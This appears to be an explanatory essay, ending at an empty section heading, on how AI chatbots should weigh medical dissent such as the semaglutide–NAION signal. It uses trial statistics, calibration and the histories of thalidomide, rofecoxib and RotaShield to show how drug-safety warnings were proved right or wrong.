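# How cautious AI models should be about medical dissent, judged against its historical record

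## What medical dissent is and what a model has to decide

Medical dissent, or medical contrarianism, is a claim about a treatment, vaccine or disease that contradicts the prevailing medical or regulatory position. Such a claim may be right or wrong. Early warnings about thalidomide and rofecoxib were medical dissent, and so was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. People now bring such claims to AI models, meaning the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A user might write: "I take Ozempic for my diabetes. I read that it can make you go blind. Is that true, and are doctors playing it down?"

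Suppose the question arrives in August 2024. Ozempic is a brand of semaglutide, a GLP-1 receptor agonist. Drugs in this class mimic a gut hormone and lower blood sugar and appetite. A month earlier, *JAMA Ophthalmology* had published a study linking semaglutide to non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION), a rare condition that can permanently damage sight in one eye. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not require a warning for another 27 months, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026).

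Many people ask chatbots about their treatments. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% use them for information about treatments. In a separate survey by West Health and Gallup, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, 14% of people who used AI for health information had skipped a visit to a provider because of it.

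### Five ways to answer

A model can refuse the Ozempic question and send the user to a doctor. Refusing avoids spreading an error, but it leaves the user with whatever they had already read. Refusals are also uncommon. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 250 health questions worded to steer them towards misinformation and got two refusals, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

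A model can rebut the claim by telling the user that Ozempic does not cause blindness, but nobody had the evidence to say that flatly in August 2024. FDA reviewers saw several limitations in the July study but still decided that the question needed further work.

Repeating the official position is easier to defend. A model would say that the US label has no warning about NAION and that patients should talk to their doctor before changing treatment, but that answer depends on the date and the country. Pharmacy Business' *MHRA revises semaglutide product information for rare risk of eye disease* reported that the British regulator revised its semaglutide information in February 2026. The FDA acted nine months later, so the official answers in Britain and the US differed for most of 2026.

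A fourth option is to describe the evidence and give a probability. The user would learn that one study at one hospital had found an association, that the patients there were unusual, and how likely the drug was to be the cause. This kind of answer can create false balance by presenting a weakly supported claim as if the evidence for it were as strong as the evidence for a well supported one. Nicholas Tiller, who ran the 250-question test, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that an answer from the chatbot Grok about COVID-19 vaccines had "elements of false balance".

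Finally, the model can endorse the claim: yes, Ozempic blinds people, and doctors are hiding it.

### Two kinds of caution

Either a denial or an alarm could seem cautious here, because a model can be cautious about the claim or about the product. Caution about the claim means reluctance to repeat something unproven, and it guards against a false alarm, which is a warning about a harm the product does not cause. Caution about the product means reluctance to let someone keep taking a drug that may hurt them, and it guards against a missed warning, which is a true warning that people dismissed, suppressed or ignored. In August 2024, the first kind of caution would have led a model to reassure the Ozempic user, and the second to suggest stopping until more was known.

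Stopping semaglutide has its own dangers, because it treats diabetes and doctors also prescribe it to lower cardiovascular risk. The FDA took this into account when it eventually advised clinicians to consider ending treatment in patients who develop NAION, unless the benefits clearly outweigh the risk, and to tell patients to report sudden vision loss at once. It did not advise patients without NAION to stop.

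Each possible response therefore has its own threshold, the probability above which giving it does less expected harm than withholding it. Telling a user to see a doctor quickly if one eye goes dim does almost no harm, so even a small chance that the warning is true justifies it. Telling a user with diabetes to give up a working drug requires a much higher probability that the claim behind the advice is true.

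The terms "safety critique" and "health misinformation" separate the parts of the user's question. A safety critique is dissent that says a product causes harm and offers evidence that others can check. The July 2024 study is one, since its method and numbers are published. Health misinformation is a health claim that is false or misleading on the best evidence available at the time, whatever the speaker's intent. A post claiming that Ozempic commonly blinds its users would have been misinformation in 2024 and still would be now. Because the test is the evidence available at the time, later findings don't turn an honest safety critique into misinformation or a baseless rumour into good evidence.

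### What trials can and cannot show

Knowledge of a drug's harms starts with clinical trials, which are smaller than many patients assume. Under the FDA's 2005 guidance for companies, *Premarketing Risk Assessment*, a drug for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening should normally be given to 1,500 people before it is marketed, of whom 300 to 600 take it for six months and 100 for a year. The FDA acknowledges that even large trial programmes will not find every risk, and that some will emerge only when tens of thousands or millions of people use the drug.

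*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before its approval in Europe between 2011 and 2023. The median was 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, and 1,787 for the rest. About half of the 498 medicines had been given to fewer than 1,000 people.

A simple formula, the rule of three, shows what such numbers can rule out. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons, crediting the Canadian statistician Hanley. Let *p* be the true risk of a harm for each patient. The chance that one patient escapes it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of *n* independent patients escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still compatible with seeing no cases, at the usual 95% level, is the *p* for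 which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small risks ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The approximation is close even in small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact value is 14%.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug's trials suffers a particular harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer it.

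| People studied, with no cases seen | Highest risk still open (95% level) |
|---|---|
| 100 (FDA's norm for a full year of use) | 1 in 33 |
| 333 (median orphan medicine in the EU) | 1 in 111 |
| 1,787 (median other medicine in the EU) | about 1 in 600 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9,772 (median vaccine in the EU) | about 1 in 3,300 |

Vaccines do best in this comparison, though public distrust of them is high, as Bouwman and colleagues remark.

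The row for a full year of use matters because some harms take time to appear. Regulators approved Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, in 2012 after 1,165 people had used it in trials, none of them for longer than three days. It later turned out to be associated with a higher rate of skin cancer, and it left the European market in 2020. Treating more patients for three days would not have revealed this unless the trials had also followed them for long enough afterwards.

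The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, but it can't show how far below that limit the true risk lies. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that treating the limit as the risk, to be conservative, can backfire when the number is used to make a decision. They recommend combining the trial result with everything else known about the drug and related drugs, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". A chatbot that told users of a new drug "the risk could be 1 in 600" would be making the mistake of treating the limit as the risk.

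### From a report to a label change or withdrawal

After a product is approved, the first hint of an unknown harm often comes from a spontaneous report, in which a clinician, patient or company voluntarily reports that a harm followed the product's use. Regulators deliberately require little evidence for these reports. The European Medicines Agency's page *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks anyone with a suspected side effect to report it even if it is unclear whether the medicine was responsible.

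Counts of such reports are therefore easy to misread. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), had received 23 reports of ischaemic optic neuropathy in people taking semaglutide, 10 with tirzepatide and 3 with liraglutide, according to AusDoc's *GLP-1 RAs get boxed warning*. Those 36 reports don't show how many people took the drugs. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) puts the ordinary incidence of NAION in people over 50 at 2.3 to 10.2 cases per 100,000 a year, so among half a million people of that age, between about 12 and 51 would develop it every year with no drug involved. Many real cases also never reach a regulator, so the counts can neither establish nor rule out that the drugs cause the condition.

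Reports or a study may provide a signal, which is information suggesting a possible new link between a product and a harm. A signal is strong enough to justify investigation but is not proof. Researchers search report databases for signals. *A Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Ocular Adverse Events Associated with GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (2026), for example, used FDA's public database. Regulators also handle signals routinely. At its October 2026 meeting, the EMA's safety committee took up one about human normal immunoglobulin medicines, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026).

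The signal linking semaglutide to NAION came from the July 2024 study, which looked back at patients of neuro-ophthalmologists at one academic institution and compared those on semaglutide with those on other drugs. Among patients with type 2 diabetes, NAION occurred at about four times the rate in the semaglutide group (hazard ratio 4.28, 95% confidence interval 1.62 to 11.29). Patients already referred to an eye-nerve specialist are a poor sample of everyone who takes the drug, and the interval is wide enough to fit either a modest effect or a very large one.

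Confirmatory studies come next. Pharmacy Times sets out what FDA did. Single trials had few NAION cases or none, so the agency pooled 126 randomised trials with 134,253 patients. It found 15 probable cases, 10 in people on GLP-1 drugs and 5 in people on placebo. That is 6.4 cases per 100,000 person-years against 3.8 in the comparison groups. (A person-year is one person followed for one year.)

Cirrone (2026), in *FDA orders new warning labels on Ozempic, Wegovy*, gave the same result as a 68% higher rate. Both versions are correct, but only the first shows a user that the difference is 2.6 cases per 100,000 person-years, or one extra case for about every 38,000 people treated for a year. Fifteen cases are also so few that, if the drugs had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in four, according to a simple calculation that ignores differences between the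 trials.

FDA also followed adults with type 2 diabetes who started one of three classes of drug between 2019 and 2024. GLP-1 drugs carried a higher risk of NAION than DPP-4 inhibitors (hazard ratio 1.43, interval 1.02 to 2.01). The difference between GLP-1 drugs and SGLT-2 inhibitors was smaller and not statistically significant (1.19, interval 0.91 to 1.54). Animal studies did not identify a mechanism. The more rigorous published observational studies consistently found an increased risk, which is probably the best reason to take the link seriously, but FDA's estimates were much lower than the fourfold figure from 2024.

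On 9 November 2026 the agency required a warning on every drug in the class. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) describes a "potential increased risk". Australia's regulator chose a boxed warning, a more prominent format. A label change means that regulators think doctors and patients should know about a possible harm, and they can decide this well before anyone has proved that the drug causes it.

Regulators can also reverse an official position. The Medical Letter explains that three GLP-1 drugs for weight loss used to carry a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour because older weight-loss drugs had shown that risk. HCPLive (2026) reported that FDA asked the companies to remove the warning in January 2026, after an analysis of 91 placebo-controlled trials found no increase in that risk.

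Withdrawal for safety reasons, the last step on this route, is rare. Of the 498 medicines that Bouwman and colleagues studied, 42 had left the market by October 2025, but only one, Picato, left for that reason.

### Calibration

The probabilities a model attaches to its answers should be calibrated, meaning they should match how often those answers are right. Of the claims it gives a 70% probability, about 70% should turn out to be true.

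Suppose a model assesses 100 newly reported harms, and research later confirms 30 of them. The model gave 40 of the reports a 60% probability of being real, and 24 of those were confirmed. It gave the other 60 a 10% probability, and 6 of those were confirmed. Its probabilities matched the outcomes exactly. A model that accepted every official denial and gave all 100 reports a probability of 2% would have predicted 2 confirmations, which is 28 too few. A model that accepted every alarming report and gave each one 90% would have predicted 90, which is 60 too many.

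Calibration alone is not enough, because a model also has to separate more likely claims from less likely ones. A model that gave 30% to all 100 reports would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless to the person asking about Ozempic, who would get the same number for a careful hospital study as for a rumour.

The user also needs separate estimates of how likely it is that the drug causes the harm at all and how often the harm would occur if it does. A model could reasonably think it more likely than not that GLP-1 drugs cause some cases of NAION and still tell the user that the yearly chance of such a case is a small fraction of 1%. Confusing the two estimates leads a model either to deny a harm because it is rare or to alarm the user by treating a probable link as a probable injury.

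One answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated. If the link with NAION turns out to be causal, 40% may still have been a reasonable estimate for a model to give in August 2024. Testing calibration requires a large number of past warnings that have since proved right or wrong.

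## Warnings that proved right

Critics of medicine often cite thalidomide and rofecoxib to argue that officials ignore warnings. Both warnings were right, but the evidence looked uncertain at first, which is easy to forget in hindsight. As more evidence emerged in stages over several years, a careful outsider with no access to company files and no stake in the answer should have changed their view at each stage.

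### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. It promoted the drug as safer than barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills of the time, because people apparently did not die from an overdose of it, as they could from barbiturates. German pharmacies sold thalidomide without a prescription, and doctors in several countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea.

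In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell the drug. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, which Kelsey did in November. Many of the clinical reports read like testimonials from friendly doctors, and the company had too little data on long-term use and on how the body absorbed the drug.

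None of this was evidence of harm. At the end of 1960, an outsider should have believed only that nobody had shown the drug to be safe, even though it had been sold in Germany for three years.

The first specific warning was about nerve damage. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish general practitioner, who had seen four patients develop numbness and tingling in their feet and hands after taking thalidomide for many months. Kelsey read it in February 1961 and asked the company what it knew. Grünenthal had been receiving similar reports since 1959. Four cases of an unusual complaint in one practice, all in long-term users, made nerve damage likely enough for a doctor to stop prescribing long courses of the drug, especially since it was only a sleeping pill.

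In May 1961 Kelsey also asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. She had no reports of malformed babies, but she reasoned that a drug able to damage an adult's nerves might also affect a fetus, and her wartime research on malaria drugs had taught her that a fetus may not break a drug down as an adult does. The company had no adequate evidence. Telling a pregnant woman that month that there was "no evidence" of harm to babies would have been literally correct but badly misleading, because nobody had properly looked for it.

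The evidence on babies came in November. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had been visiting families whose children had phocomelia, a very rare malformation in which the long bones of the arms or legs are stunted or missing. He asked the mothers about X-rays, foods, detergents and medicines. When he began to suspect thalidomide, he went back and asked about it by name, and more of them remembered taking it. Some hadn't mentioned it earlier because they thought it was too harmless to matter.

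A known weakness of that method is that mothers of affected children search their memories harder than other mothers do, and a leading question makes this worse. An outsider who heard Lenz speak at a medical meeting in Düsseldorf on 18 November could reasonably have wanted to see prescriptions or a second group of patients before being sure. A newspaper published his suspicion on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug almost at once.

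The second group of patients was in Australia. On 16 December *The Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, a Sydney obstetrician whose later warning about another drug ended in disgrace. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He gave no counts. If he had seen 3 affected babies among 15 such mothers, the ordinary rate would produce at least that many by chance in about one in 750 groups of that size. Someone who watches many drugs and many injuries will eventually meet a coincidence like that, so McBride's letter alone would not have settled the matter. Combined with Lenz's findings of the same kind of limb defect on another continent, it nearly did. By January 1962, when Lenz reported that he had seen 52 affected infants whose mothers had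 taken the drug and that colleagues had written to him about 115 more, an outsider should have been nearly certain.

Some regulators and companies withdrew thalidomide much faster than others. The British distributor withdrew it within days of Grünenthal, but Canadian companies sold it until March 1962, and Japan's recall began only that September. Connecting the drug to the malformations took much longer. Four years passed between the German launch and Lenz's alarm, and no country had a system for collecting reports of malformed babies and matching them to medicines. The usual estimate is that more than 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations, and many died in infancy. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials.

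Kelsey refused to treat missing evidence as a sign of safety, which protected American families from a harm that nobody had yet described. She did not foresee the disaster, though she is usually remembered as having done so.

### Rofecoxib and the VIGOR trial

Heart attacks are much harder to trace to a drug than phocomelia. A few babies with an extremely rare defect stand out, but older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, and no doctor can tell by examining a patient whether a painkiller caused one. The case against rofecoxib therefore rested on comparing heart attack rates.

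Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999. The drug relieved pain and inflammation by blocking only one form of an enzyme, COX-2. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen, known as non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), also block the other form, COX-1, which removes protection from the stomach lining and can cause ulcers and bleeding.

Researchers had reason to worry about rofecoxib's effect on the heart before it went on sale. COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clots, and COX-1 helps platelets make thromboxane, which promotes clots. A drug that lowered prostacyclin but not thromboxane might therefore make clots more likely. *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which Merck wrote for the agency's outside advisers, describes the company's response. In eight early trials with about 5,400 arthritis patients,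 the relative risk of a serious clotting event on rofecoxib compared with older NSAIDs was 0.92 (95% interval 0.50 to 1.67), where 1 means no difference. An outsider in 1999 should therefore have seen a plausible mechanism with no data to support it, and an interval that did not rule out a two-thirds increase in risk.

The data came in March 2000 from the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research trial, or VIGOR. Merck randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. As Merck had hoped, rofecoxib cut stomach ulcers, perforations and bleeds by 54%. But 45 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 19 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00). *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* gives the absolute risks as 1.1% and 0.5%.

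Heart attacks accounted for most of the gap, and readers of the published paper could easily have missed its size. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the published paper gave the stomach results as rofecoxib's risk relative to naproxen's, but the heart attack results as naproxen's risk relative to rofecoxib's. The relative risk of 0.2 for heart attacks sounds like a benefit of naproxen, but it is equivalent to a fivefold risk with rofecoxib.

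The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, wrote in *Expression of Concern* that at least two of its authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. Without them, there were 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the comparison group, a relative risk of 4.25. Including them raised the count to 20 against 4 and the relative risk to 5.00 (confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). Since 4.25 was already alarming, the omission alone did not make the drug look safe. It mattered more for a secondary claim, that the danger was confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among the other patients, including the missing cases raised the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00, although the confidence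 interval still included 1.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. It could also be due to chance. Merck favoured the naproxen explanation and had evidence worth considering. In a laboratory comparison of several NSAIDs, only naproxen suppressed platelet clumping almost completely from one dose to the next, much as aspirin does. A related drug, flurbiprofen, had reduced heart attacks by 71% in a trial of 464 heart patients. Merck also had data from two continuing placebo-controlled trials in elderly people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. In September 2000, the relative risk of clotting events in those trials with 25 mg of rofecoxib, compared with placebo, was 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35).

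If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks to produce the fivefold difference in VIGOR. Aspirin prevents about a third in people at high risk. If naproxen were as protective as aspirin, accounting for that would reduce the ratio from 5.00 to about 3.3 (5.00 × 0.67), and the lower end of its interval from 1.68 to about 1.1. Naproxen could therefore explain part of the difference, and naproxen and chance together could explain nearly all of it, but the simplest interpretation was that rofecoxib was doing some harm, at least at 50 mg.

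At the end of 2000, an outsider could reasonably have thought it slightly more likely than not that rofecoxib caused heart attacks. The Alzheimer's data were a good reason not to be much more confident.

The FDA published its reviewers' files for a February 2001 meeting of its advisers. Berman quotes one reviewer, Shari Targum, who noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's theory. She also said that on heart safety "naproxen would be the preferred drug" whatever the mechanism. This second point was more useful because a patient could choose between the two pills without knowing which one was responsible for the difference in heart risk.

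At the rates in the VIGOR trial, 1,000 patients who took rofecoxib for a year instead of naproxen would have had about 8 fewer gastrointestinal perforations, obstructions and major bleeds, and about 6 more heart attacks. That could have been a sensible trade for someone with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart, but it was a poor one for someone with angina. Merck had excluded patients with recent or serious heart disease from the trial.

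### The outside critics and the withdrawal

In August 2001 three cardiologists, Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, published the best-known early critique in *JAMA*. They noted that the yearly heart attack rate was 0.74% with rofecoxib in VIGOR and 0.80% with the rival drug celecoxib in its own large trial, compared with 0.52% in the placebo groups of aspirin trials. The comparison was weak because people with rheumatoid arthritis, like those in VIGOR, have more heart disease than the healthy volunteers in aspirin trials. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol did not claim to have proved harm, and they asked for a trial designed to measure heart risk.

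No such trial began that year. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that researchers pressed the FDA to request further safety testing and that the agency only had Merck add precautions to the label. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005) records that the FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 but the label did not change until 11 April 2002. Merck advertised the drug heavily throughout those 22 months.

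Merck considered a dedicated heart trial but chose instead to combine heart data from three placebo-controlled trials with other purposes, which were to enrol more than 25,000 people in total. Meanwhile, its Alzheimer's trials finished in 2003. Their relative risk of 1.01 for clotting events (0.67 to 1.53) appeared reassuring, but 36 patients died while taking rofecoxib and 19 while taking placebo, a statistically significant difference. Merck saw no pattern in the causes of death that suggested the drug was responsible.

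David Graham, associate director for science in the FDA's own Office of Drug Safety, and his team studied the medical records of about 1.4 million patients of the Californian health insurer Kaiser Permanente and presented their findings in August 2004. In the version they later published, the risk of serious heart disease was about 1.6 times as high for patients on rofecoxib as for patients on celecoxib, and 3.6 times as high at doses above 25 mg. Merck gave such studies little weight because insurers had steered the new drugs towards sicker patients. That objection is fair against comparisons with older NSAIDs but much weaker against a comparison with celecoxib, which insurers restricted in the same way.

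By then an outsider should have thought harm likely at high doses and more likely than not at ordinary ones. A month later, one of Merck's three trials showed that the drug did cause harm. The Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx trial, or APPROVe, had given 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-five people on rofecoxib and 25 on placebo had a confirmed clotting event, a relative risk of 1.96 (1.20 to 3.19) in the first analysis. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives the published rates as 1.5 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, which is about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year. The trial's safety board recommended stopping treatment on 17 September 2004. Merck heard on 23 September and withdrew the drug worldwide a week later, after about 80 million people had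 taken it.

Later evidence undermined Merck's claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use, which would have meant that most patients were not affected. NEJM Clinician (2006) reported that NEJM had corrected the APPROVe paper because it misdescribed a statistical test, and that the journal's statistical consultant thought the data could not show that shorter courses were safe. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, added long-term follow-up. According to HealthDay, it counted 59 people with events in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, and the relative risk stayed much the same over time.

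Estimates of the total harm from rofecoxib vary widely. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure comes from multiplying 80 million users by APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients. But patients in APPROVe took the drug daily for up to three years, while many other users took it for weeks, so 1.3 million is probably far too high. Graham's team estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

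### Could anyone have known in 2000?

Five weeks after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues argued in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) that the company should have done so years earlier. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which pools trials and adds each one in the order its data became available, to see what a reader could have known at each date. The 18 trials compared rofecoxib with a placebo or another NSAID in people with arthritis or back pain. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients in both arms, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.30 (95% CI 1.22 to 4.33). A year later it was 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02).

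VIGOR did most of the work. Before it entered the analysis, the pooled trials held 16 heart attacks and gave no sign of a problem. VIGOR alone added 24. The meta-analysis was therefore exposed to the same naproxen objection as the trial, and Walling (2005), in *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*, sets out the results that bear on it:

| Rofecoxib compared with | Relative risk of heart attack (95% interval) |
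|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) |
| NSAIDs other than naproxen | 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) |
| Naproxen | 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) |
| All comparators | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) |

A defender of Merck would see the pattern that the naproxen theory predicts, with no excess of heart attacks compared with placebo and a large excess compared with naproxen. Jüni and colleagues replied that the three estimates did not differ by more than chance could explain (P = 0.41). That is true, but with so few heart attacks the test was unlikely to detect a real difference, and the placebo estimate is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a tripling of risk. Their second argument, which is better, pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found a relative risk of heart attack of 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99). If naproxen's effect is that small, a harmless rofecoxib would have looked about 1.16 times as risky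 as naproxen in VIGOR, but the observed figure was 5.

Merck called the analysis neither comprehensive nor new and complained that it left out two important studies, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. Andreas Moan of Merck's Norwegian branch argued in *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?", 2005) that Jüni and colleagues had pooled data that cannot properly be combined. He quoted the Swedish drug regulator, which had concluded that no controlled data before APPROVe suggested that heart attack risk differed between rofecoxib and placebo.

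The critics had a point about the placebo evidence. Jüni and colleagues covered only muscle and joint conditions, so they left out the Alzheimer's trials, which supplied much of the evidence comparing rofecoxib with placebo. Their pooled figure supports a strong warning from late 2000, but it does not establish on its own that rofecoxib was worse than no drug.

Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues addressed that gap in 2009. They pooled the individual records of 20,152 people from all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials and counted clotting events and deaths from any cause. The P value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect.

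| Trial data collected by | Relative risk against placebo (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | .07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | .05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | .02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | <.001 |

On these figures, the evidence from placebo comparisons reached conventional statistical significance more than three years before the withdrawal. Merck rejected the result in a statement in ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*, calling the methods unreliable and saying it first saw a difference from placebo in the APPROVe results. The two sides disagreed partly because Merck's pooled analyses covered heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths, whereas Ross and colleagues included every death, which gave more weight to the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Repeatedly testing data as they accumulate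 also makes it easier to reach P = .05 by chance, which is a reason to treat June 2001 as the date of a serious suspicion, although the figure for April 2002 is harder to dismiss.

No outsider could have done this calculation at the time. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reported that six of the trials were unpublished and came to light only through lawsuits against Merck, and that the undisclosed data covered 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe. It also noted that all the authors had worked as consultants for the people suing, which is a reason to check their choices closely, although the data could be obtained only through those lawsuits.

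Ordinary medical records might have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk earlier. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records to compare each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use some months earlier. Using only the first two years of data, to May 2001, they found about four times the risk (3.94, with an interval of 1.88 to 8.25). A more conventional comparison between patients needed three years of data and found 1.46 times the risk. The fourfold figure is probably inflated, because the within-patient method exaggerates risk while prescriptions for a drug are rising, and because the researchers already knew rofecoxib was harmful when they began. Still, the records existed in 2001 and would have justified a closer look.

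### RotaShield, 1998 to 1999

Officials can also raise the alarm themselves. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and can block it. That difference could easily have been due to chance, so doctors began using the vaccine, with the condition mentioned on its label.

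By early July 1999 the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects spontaneous reports for the US government, had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. In 12 of them the illness began within a week of a dose. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by then, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 of them would develop the condition in the week after a dose by coincidence alone, so a simple count showed no excess.

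The CDC nevertheless asked doctors on 16 July to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Its staff knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and coincidence would not explain why most of the reports followed the first dose. The follow-up study compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The odds of the condition were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose than without the vaccine. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, 14 months after it was licensed. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, or about one extra case among all the infants vaccinated in the original trials.

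An outsider who read about the 15 reports in July 1999 should have thought the link quite possible and waited a few months for the answer. Someone who cited the reports as proof would have been right about the link, but the reports weren't enough to prove it.

### What the successful warners had in common

The people who gave these warnings had access to data that most of the public did not. Lenz had examined the children and questioned their mothers himself. Graham had the records of a large insurer. Jüni and colleagues wrote that their analysis would have been impossible without the FDA's files, and the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper also became public through those files. Most patients who suspected Vioxx in 2001 had only their own experience, and one person's heart attack is almost no evidence of what caused it.

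Their claims were also narrow. Lenz and McBride said that one drug, taken in early pregnancy, caused a particular group of malformations. They did not say that sedatives were dangerous or that drug companies were lying. Researchers later narrowed the dangerous period to about two weeks, beginning roughly 20 days after conception. The CDC was concerned about a single bowel condition in the days after a dose of RotaShield.

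These warnings were specific enough to be proved wrong. If Lenz had been wrong, children with phocomelia would have kept being born at the same rate after Grünenthal stopped selling the drug. Instead, these births dwindled in West Germany from the summer of 1962, about eight months later. If the critics of rofecoxib (Vioxx) had been wrong, APPROVe could have ended with equal numbers of heart attacks in both groups, and Topol and his co-authors had asked for a trial that might have proved them wrong. Merck's theory about naproxen was just as testable, but the company never ran a trial to see whether naproxen prevented heart attacks. When Merck scientist Alise Reicin later had to explain why the company had not gathered more evidence, she replied, according to Pink Sheet, that it had tested naproxen in an experimental model of clotting and that the more important question was whether Vioxx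 itself was safe.

Kelsey fits this description only in part. She had the data and asked precise questions, but she made no claim about birth defects that a test could have refuted. She held that the company had to supply the evidence, which is a reasonable rule for a regulator deciding whether to approve a new sedative. The rule is less helpful for a drug that millions of people already take, because stopping a treatment can also do harm.

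## Warnings that proved wrong or stayed in dispute

Bendectin, a tablet for morning sickness, shows that stopping a treatment over a false alarm can do harm. The American company Merrell Dow withdrew it worldwide in June 1983 after years of claims that it caused birth defects. For the next 30 years, American women had no FDA-approved drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy.

### Bendectin and birth defects

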